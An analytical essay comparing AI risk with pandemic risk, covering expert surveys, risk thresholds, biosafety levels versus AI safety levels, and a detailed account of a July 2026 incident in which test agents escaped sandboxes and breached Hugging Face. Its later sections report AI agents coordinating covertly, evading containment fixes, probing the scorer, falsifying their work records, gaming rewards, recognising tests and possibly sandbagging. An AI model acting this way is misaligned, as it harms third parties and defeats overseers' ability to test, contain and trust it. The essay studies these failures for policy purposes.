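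The results depend heavily on the definition. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier forecasting tournament required about 800 million deaths, and that such tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They describe their own averages as expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and people may choose a field partly because they think its dangers are serious.

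The 18 risks cannot be added together either. Many overlap, since the same AI-assisted attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the survey had no question about the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. To compare AI with pandemics, for example in a national risk register, a government would have to ask the same people about the same death toll over the same period. The 2022 tournament came much closer to this than the Delphi study, which did not cover pandemics as a separate risk.

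### Engineered pathogens have no base rate either

Engineered pandemics have no base rate either, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI is a special case. Marani and colleagues' curve describes natural diseases, and an engineered pathogen need not follow it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bounds offer no guarantee against risks that early humans did not face, including biological warfare. They think human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this relies far more on speculation.

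Ord's figures suggest the same conclusion. His odds for engineered pandemics are more than 300 times his odds for natural ones, but his odds for AI are only about three times those for engineered pandemics. These are one philosopher's judgements, so they cannot prove where to divide the risks. But they show that someone can consider AI the greatest risk and still see a much wider gap between natural and engineered pandemics than between engineered pandemics and AI.

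Analysts have more evidence about engineered pathogens than about AI systems that escape control. They can split the danger into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year there is a 10 percent chance that someone tries to cause a pandemic, a 1 percent chance that the attempt produces a working pathogen, and a 10 percent chance that the pathogen then spreads worldwide. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that year. Past weapons programmes offer some evidence about the first two steps, and natural outbreaks offer a good deal about the third.

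Even so, if each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the odds could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370, a far wider range than for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

The same approach works for some AI risks. Analysts can estimate losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks partly from earlier cyberattacks, and trials can measure how much AI helps people with laboratory biology. Loss of control is much harder to estimate this way because there is no record of how often a capable system would pursue a harmful goal or how often people would stop it. The largest difference in historical evidence is therefore between natural pandemics and human-made dangers, with a smaller difference between misuse and loss of control. These differences are not a good reason to separate all AI risks from all pandemic risks.

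### Setting limits without frequencies

Some regulators state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

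Flying a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers estimate its failure rate by combining the known failure rates of its parts with an understanding of how those parts work together. A regulator can therefore do without a record of the whole system if there are good records of its components. AI developers mostly lack this kind of evidence too, because researchers still understand little about how models work internally.

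Koessler and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend choosing an acceptable level of risk and using it to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. For example, a company would first state how large an increase in the risk of a biological attack it could accept. It would then map the ways a model might contribute to such an attack and work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit. After that, staff would mainly need to test for those abilities, which is easier than estimating the probability of an attack every time.

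Computing power can serve as an earlier and cruder filter. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, but it is easy to measure and can be forecast before training begins. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely rather than to decide which are too dangerous.

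Using capability thresholds still requires judging probabilities. Whether a model that helps novices with biology is too dangerous depends partly on how many novices would try to make a weapon. No one knows that number, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate it low. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates, and argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the thresholds. Regulators can also require precautions that do not depend on a frequency estimate, such as using the best available technology or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

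None of these methods is specific to AI. A biosecurity regulator can restrict work that would make a virus more dangerous even with no idea how often someone will try to release an engineered virus. For human-made risks, AI and biosecurity regulators could therefore set limits the same way, though they would need different experts to decide which capabilities or properties should trigger those limits.

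## Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Laboratories assign work with dangerous organisms to one of four biosafety levels (BSL), each with its own practices, equipment and building requirements. They do so without first estimating how often an accident would start a pandemic. In 2023, Anthropic adapted the scheme for its AI safety levels (ASL), and other developers later adopted similar frameworks. Any such scheme relies on people judging the hazard correctly before they choose the safeguards.

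### How a laboratory chooses a level

Laboratory staff first assess the organism. The fifth edition of the standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, names three main hazards: its ability to infect, the severity of the disease, and the lack of prevention or treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses similar criteria to define four risk groups. Organisms in group 1 are unlikely to make people ill. Those in group 4, such as Marburg virus, usually cause serious disease, pass readily between hosts and have no widely available treatment.

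Staff then look at the planned procedure. In the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, WHO calls it a misconception that an organism's risk group directly determines the biosafety level, because the procedure and the staff's skill also affect the risk. For SARS-CoV-2, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised BSL-2 for routine diagnostic tests but BSL-3 for growing the virus, which produces far more of it.

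| Level | Typical organisms | Main barriers and practices |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill | Open bench, hand-washing, no food in the laboratory |
| BSL-2 | Organisms of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open handling, inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
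| BSL-4 | Life-threatening organisms, often without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully closed cabinets, an isolated zone, a shower on leaving |

Outside approval is less consistent than this scale suggests. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself in its foreword as advisory and not intended as regulation. American institutions that receive federal money for work with engineered genetic material need a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. The rules are much stricter for a government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register to hold anything on the list, federal inspectors visit them and can suspend their registration, and the FBI vets their staff. A privately funded laboratory that works with an unlisted organism may need no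 outside permission.

### How Anthropic adapted the levels

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described its AI safety levels as "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. The company first names a dangerous ability as a capability threshold. Its staff then test whether a model has that ability, and if it does, the company must put the matching safeguards in place.

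ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could sometimes provide information relevant to biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model required ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. Testers had to count abilities that could be added for less than 1 percent of the cost of training the model, since someone who stole the model could add them.

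Each AI safety level combined containment measures, which protect a model against theft or escape, with deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it. A virology laboratory does not need similar deployment measures because it does not offer its cultures to the public.

Anthropic also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels would cover systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

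In October 2024, Anthropic began using "ASL" only for a set of safeguards and no longer for a model. This brought the term closer to "biosafety level", which describes the laboratory rather than the germ. The company also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks, and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

### From ASL-3 to the thresholds of 2026

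That change shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that in May 2025 the company had not yet determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3. Because staff could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, the policy required the stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic uses separate AI programs, called classifiers, to monitor conversations and block dangerous requests in real time, and more powerful classifiers to look afterwards for requests that got past them. Some users are exempt from these blocks, which resembles the biosafety practice of considering who is doing the work as well as what they are working with.

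Anthropic has changed its thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and dropped that threshold. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company kept only the more demanding one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic may have had good reason to drop a threshold that staff could not measure well, but a laboratory that found its virus hard to classify could not rewrite the official risk groups.

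The rewrite also ended the plan for a series of increasingly strict levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. ASL-4 therefore never became the detailed standard the 2023 policy promised. The company still uses ASL to describe safeguards already in place and kept those of ASL-3, but it dropped its earlier pledge to pause. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, while the American biosafety manual went through six editions between 1984 and 2020.

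Judgements about individual models have largely replaced the levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed. Biologists assessing an organism also start from what they know about a similar one. On 1 September, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

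Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the model's system card estimated that AI had sped up progress by at least 1.5 times. The threshold was a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably had not met it. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the investor filing was based on what Anthropic expected of future models. Preparing for a model before it exists is closer to biosafety than waiting for its test results, provided the forecast is accurate.

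### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two main levels. A model is "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. For example, a model that is Critical in cybersecurity could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against High capabilities before release, and against Critical ones even during development.

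In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. A BSL-4 laboratory keeps the whole organism inside, whereas OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, restricts some of its abilities, and sells access to the rest. This protects the public only as long as the model keeps refusing, because the version every customer uses is still capable of dangerous cyber work.

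The two companies do not measure the same hazards either. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company blocks some cyber tasks in practice. By contrast, two virologists at different institutions would normally find the same risk group for Marburg virus. A regulator could fix this inconsistency fairly easily by setting common thresholds, so it is a weak reason to think that graded levels cannot work for AI.

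### Approval, barriers and personal danger

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund say the company is in effect assessing itself. They also report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A laboratory that wants to avoid an expensive move to BSL-4 has a similar incentive, so it helps to have an inspector who gains nothing from the work.

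Outside reviewers have begun to examine AI companies, but they lack an inspector's powers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August risk report using extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check most of the reasoning. A government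 inspector could see the same confidential evidence and also order changes.

The safeguards differ more deeply. A high-efficiency air filter traps at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, and engineers can confirm this with a test aerosol. A classifier has to recognise dangerous requests in any wording, and unlike particles, the people making those requests keep looking for wording that will get through. For this reason, Anthropic expects to keep its safeguards against biological misuse effective but offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt.

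Much of ASL-3 is closer to biosecurity than to biosafety. Biosafety means protecting people from germs, and biosecurity means keeping germs from people who might steal or misuse them. The fifth edition of the CDC and NIH biosafety manual lists laboratory workers first among the people containment protects, whereas Anthropic's policies mostly treat staff as a possible threat. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the industry include controls that would stop a company's chief executive from misusing a model. ASL-3 does not go that far. In the month it came into force, Anthropic amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning people with legitimate access and the skill to abuse it, from the threats it covers.

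The rules for listed pathogens, which require registration, vetting and inspections, may be a better guide for AI safeguards than biosafety levels, because AI engineers, unlike virologists, run little personal risk. Biologists accept these rules because one person's theft of a pathogen could endanger everyone, and the theft of an AI model could do the same.

### Models that recognise tests

Both schemes depend on judging the hazard correctly, and for AI that judgement relies heavily on tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tracked this ability through an experimental training run. The share of cases in which the model showed it rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

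The same researchers tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models noticing the test.

A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

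(1 − a) × r

If r is 10 percent and a is 20.6 percent, the tests would show a rate of 7.9 percent, which is tolerably close to the true rate. If the model recognised 95 percent of the tests, they would show only 0.5 percent, one-twentieth of the true rate. Testers could correct for this if they knew a, but they can count only the awareness a model reveals, for instance in its written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

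The problem extends to tests of ability, which decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that recognised such a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its February policy, the company also warns that future AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's assessment.

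A pathogen poses no such problem because it cannot represent that it is in a laboratory or change its behaviour to influence the result. Biologists do get misleading results, since a virus grown for many generations in cell culture can become milder, and an animal may react to it differently from a person. But these errors have physical causes that staff can study by changing the cells, the animal or the dose, and they do not increase systematically as the pathogen becomes more dangerous. With AI, the abilities that make a model more dangerous, such as reasoning about its situation, can also make it better at spotting a test, so the tests could become least reliable for the most dangerous models.

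This is the strongest argument in the comparison for treating AI differently, but it applies mainly to loss of control. For misuse, testers can partly get around the problem by retraining a copy of the model to perform as well as it can, or by letting experts search for ways to make it help. A model would have to resist these efforts too, and there is much less evidence that models do this than that they detect tests.

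### Provisional levels for unknown hazards

Biosafety officers would reply that they also face hazards they don't yet understand. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) reports that the sixth edition of the BMBL added risk assessment for new pathogens. A laboratory gives an unfamiliar organism a cautious provisional level, based on its relatives and on early cases, and revises the level as evidence comes in. CDC issued advice on SARS-CoV-2 within weeks of its discovery, before anyone knew exactly how deadly it was.

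The level of containment required for an organism can also change while the organism stays the same. After wild type 2 poliovirus was eradicated, WHO asked laboratories to contain it more strictly because fewer people would be immune in future. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly allowed a model to move down a level if society's defences improved, though not merely because competitors had released equally dangerous models.

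The reply rebuts the claim that biosafety works only for known hazards. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was itself a sensible provisional classification. Provisional classification is harder to extend to much more capable models, because it needs a top level that people trust to contain whatever they put in it. BSL-4 laboratories can contain every pathogen known today, but no AI company has an equivalent. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, considers the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND impossible to achieve at present. The level below it, meant to stop theft by states, appears in the policy only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

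Lowering a provisional level is also harder to justify for a model that may have recognised that it was being tested than for a virus that proves milder than feared. A regulator could still copy the practice of starting strict, but should ask for other evidence before relaxing the safeguards, such as complete logs of what the model did in real use or studies of its internal workings. Anthropic has committed to collecting both kinds of evidence once a model crosses its threshold for automated research.

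## Laboratory leaks and the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents

Containment has failed in both virology and AI, so the claim about agency can be tested on real escapes. If agency makes the difference, AI agents should have escaped by planning, which no virus can do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators have reconstructed the break-in in enough detail to compare it with a well-documented laboratory leak, the SARS infections in Beijing in 2004.

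### The Beijing leak of 2004

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but laboratories kept samples of the virus for research. Thirteen institutions in Beijing alone held them. One laboratory worker in Singapore caught SARS that September and another in Taiwan in December. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, both recovered and neither infected anyone else.

The Beijing leak spread further. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) traces it to China's National Institute of Virology. Staff there treated live virus in a BSL-3 laboratory to kill it, and others there then used the treated material in an ordinary laboratory that mainly studied diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had properly evaluated the treatment or checked each batch, and some virus probably survived. *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, in Infection Control Today,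 reports that WHO considered this the most likely cause but could not fully rule out others.

A postgraduate student at the institute fell ill on 25 March 2004. She was studying a different virus and had not entered the BSL-3 laboratory that year. She infected her mother, who was looking after her, and a hospital nurse. The nurse infected her own parents, an aunt and two patients who shared her ward. A second researcher fell ill separately in April, and blood tests later suggested that two more had caught SARS in February. There were 11 cases in all, and only the student's mother died.

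A hospital raised the alarm on 21 April, when it found SARS antibodies in the blood of the nurse, who did not work at the institute. Doctors had previously treated her for pneumonia and then for suspected tuberculosis. Doctors diagnosed the student on 23 April, 29 days after her first symptoms. Jia reports that China's disease control agency, which ran the institute, had not promptly reported its researchers' illnesses.

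The authorities then acted quickly, closing the institute on 23 April and quarantining 862 contacts in Beijing and Anhui province for 14 days. WHO declared the outbreak over on 18 May (Watts 2004, *SARS under control, but lab-safety questions remain*).

Other leaks took different routes. An influenza strain that spread around the world from 1977 closely resembled strains from about 1950, so it probably came from a frozen sample, through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. As far as anyone knows, none of these viruses had to change to escape, because people or pipes carried them out.

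### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an AI agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see everything the models could do.

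*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning with the help of AI. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

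On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in a software store that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

One agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and passed them on. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

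The attack weakened early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who noticed what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes. Late in the month, an OpenAI team sees some of this and some forbidden internet access. |
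| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared store. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, repair the flaw and start again with an empty store. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by autonomous AI agents. |
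| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack.

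As in Beijing, outsiders raised the alarm, although people inside had seen earlier signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand why communication between agents mattered. Some of its staff had noticed similar activity six weeks earlier.

### What the agents were trying to do

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected a second check, in which a program would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers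 they had.

The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The investigators' wider findings also call for caution. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Even so, they had more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' reasoning, most with small gaps, and epidemiologists have nothing comparable for a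 virus.

### Evolution and planning

A pathogen changes by mutation and selection. Copying errors produce random variants, and those that spread best become common. One infected person may carry billions of virus particles, so even rare errors will occur in some of them. This can make mutation and selection a powerful way of getting past a barrier, although selection favours only changes that help the pathogen immediately.

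Suppose a virus could pass a barrier only with two particular changes, each found in one copy in 100,000 and useless without the other. If the errors are independent, the share of copies with both is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

If the first change were useful by itself, selection could make it common, and the second would then have to appear in only one copy in 100,000. Selection cannot favour the first change for what it might make possible later.

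An agent can save a discovery for later use. One of OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face credentials a day before any agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and others used them in their own work. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, so that different groups worked on different parts of the problem.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Some bacteria also sacrifice themselves, bursting to release toxins that kill their relatives' rivals. Natural selection spread that behaviour over many generations, whereas the agents came up with sacrifices suited to this particular test within days.

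The agents also adapted to OpenAI's repairs, whereas a virus does not look for another way out when a laboratory fixes a leaking drain. By 6 July, OpenAI had repaired the flaw that gave agents control of the shared store and had emptied their message board. It resumed testing the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages and another route to the internet.

The way the agents acquired this behaviour looks more like evolution. Reinforcement learning, a training method, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting round the rules. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents became more likely to probe parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. Nobody planned this, just as nobody plans for a virus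 to adapt to the cells it is grown in. Developers can reduce the tendency by removing broken tasks and refusing to reward cheating, much as biologists can change the conditions in which they grow a virus. The July attack involved a good deal of planning, but it drew on a tendency that had developed largely without foresight.

AI agents can respond to instructions and ethical reasons, which viruses cannot, so developers also have means of control that virologists lack. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. For ethical reasons, agents also dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, but stronger instructions might help. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less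 likely to break into systems during this test. However, the company has an interest in that result, and models that recognise tests might behave differently outside them.

### Which failures needed agency

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to any computer security team. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared store, and in May the agents used them to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Hugging Face users had left their own credentials where anyone could find them. In June, staff correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

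The test itself also encouraged cheating. It included 198 tasks, 22 percent of the 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for a way round the rules. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, although it can be difficult to tell them from very hard ones.

Other features did depend on agency. The agents had to find an accidental gap in a network, connect it with gaps elsewhere and use them for a purpose. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the records, and as far as they could tell, all the alterations were small experiments. Such falsification weakens the evidence that investigators need after an escape. The Beijing investigators faced poor laboratory practice and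 late reporting, but the virus could not alter its own genetic sequence to hide where it came from. Viral genetic material from the student's mother closely matched a strain used at the institute, which helped the investigators trace the source.

On one reading, therefore, containment designed for passive hazards fails against hazards that have agency. Hundreds of agents shared what they learned about the weaknesses in OpenAI's barriers. The best support for this reading is the repair of 6 July, which was a competent response to a known flaw and would probably have been enough if the agents had not been looking for another.

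But people who defend computers have long assumed that an intruder will do that. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though they make attackers much more capable. It recommends several independent barriers, none of them assumed to be fully reliable. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens likewise plan for thieves as well as spills. The incident therefore counts against treating an AI agent like a pathogen, but not against borrowing the biosecurity measures that guard against people.

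It is also unclear how well the agents would have done against better containment. OpenAI's sandboxes depended on software that was indirectly connected to the internet. A test network with no outside connection, loaded beforehand with the programs agents need, would probably have kept these agents away from Hugging Face however well they planned. Such a network would be less convenient, and companies could not use it for models they want to sell to users online, but the inconvenience seems acceptable for a few days of testing dangerous abilities.

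### Rasmussen's leaking laboratories

On the other reading, the incident mainly shows that AI companies need the kind of rules virology already has. The virologist Angela Rasmussen makes this case as satire in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), which retells the year's AI news as if it were about virology. "Lab 1" leaks a novel virus that infects a competing laboratory, and later one that infects the Australian government, an allusion to the breach of Australia's Medicare system. The laboratories boast about how dangerous their viruses are and carry on. An imaginary member of the public asks, with growing alarm, why nobody outside the laboratories is supervising them.

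Rasmussen also targets companies other than OpenAI. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests had been set up wrongly and dated back to April. Those models may have needed less ingenuity to escape than OpenAI's did. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Rasmussen appears to mean them when "Labs 3 and 4" announce that their viruses infected "unspecified hosts", a joke about how little the companies revealed.

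A virology institute that behaved as OpenAI did would probably lose permission to continue. In Beijing, the authorities closed the institute the day after doctors identified the outbreak. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume its cyber tests, and did so two days after discovering that agents had taken control of part of its system. It stopped ExploitGym only after the July alerts, and later paused some of its training.

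The two investigations also differed in who set them up. China's health ministry appointed a panel to find the cause of the SARS outbreak, with support from WHO experts, and WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) describes a joint team entering the institute in full protective equipment. OpenAI invited its own outside investigators and agreed seven questions with them, none of which covered the effectiveness of its safeguards. Shortly before that agreement, according to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it. A government could require such investigations without deciding whether AI agents resemble viruses.

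Rasmussen has a stake in the argument because she is defending her profession against people who want to restrict it. She complains in her subtitle that "they say virologists can't be trusted to self-regulate". She writes that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", but the history does not support so strong a claim. SARS infected laboratory workers in three places within about seven months, and WHO had already issued guidance on handling the virus before the Beijing leak. American rules also do not fully cover privately funded work with unlisted organisms. Rules make leaks less likely and give someone the power to respond, but they alone do not make virology safe.

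The viruses in her story leak because the laboratories are careless, so greater care would be enough to keep them in. OpenAI was careless too, but its agents were also looking for a way out, which her parallel omits. A yearly check, like one for air filters, could miss a gap in an AI company's barriers that agents would find in an afternoon. The inspection would need to include people, or other AI systems, trying hard to break through.

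The comparison to infection also fits poorly. SARS multiplied in each new patient, so closing the institute could not end the outbreak, and health workers had to find and quarantine hundreds of people. The agents controlled Hugging Face's servers from a distance, and they lost that control once the company cut off their access. One case at OpenAI was closer to contagion. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access.

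A model that copied its own weights to outside computers would fit Rasmussen's story much better. Shutting down the developer's machines would not end the incident, because somebody would still have to find every copy.

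## Epidemic growth and AI that speeds up AI research

A model that copied its weights from computer to computer would spread much as a virus does. Recursive self-improvement would increase what AI systems can do rather than how many copies of them exist, and critics of the pandemic comparison argue that this growth could keep getting faster. Epidemics also grow very fast, so speed alone does not distinguish AI risk from pandemic risk.

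### Why epidemics slow down

Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others (an R₀ of 3) about five days after catching it. Cases then triple every five days, or double about every three. This growth is exponential because the number of new infections is proportional to the number of people already infected, so the doubling time stays the same as the outbreak grows.

This cannot go on for long, because infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune. If s is the share of the population that is still susceptible, each case infects on average this many others:

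R₀ × s

With an R₀ of 3, the result drops below 1 when s drops below a third, so infections start to fall once about two-thirds of people are immune. The many people who are infected at the peak still pass the disease on, and in the simplest model, with no precautions or vaccine, about 94 percent of the population eventually catches it. Vaccination can bring a population to the two-thirds mark with far less illness, and staying at home slows the spread well before that.

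An epidemic's percentage growth is thus highest near the beginning. It can rise again if people abandon their precautions or a more transmissible variant appears, but the spread of infection does not by itself make the next infection easier.

### A growth law for self-improvement

AI research could differ in exactly this respect, because a more capable model may be a better researcher. A simple model of that process is

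dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is AI capability, t is time in years and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p measures how strongly existing capability contributes to further progress. When p is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is exactly 1, the doubling time is constant, as in the early weeks of an epidemic. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A runs to infinity on a definite date.

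If A starts at 1, k is 1 a year and p is 1.5, that date arrives after

1 / (k × (p − 1)) = 2 years

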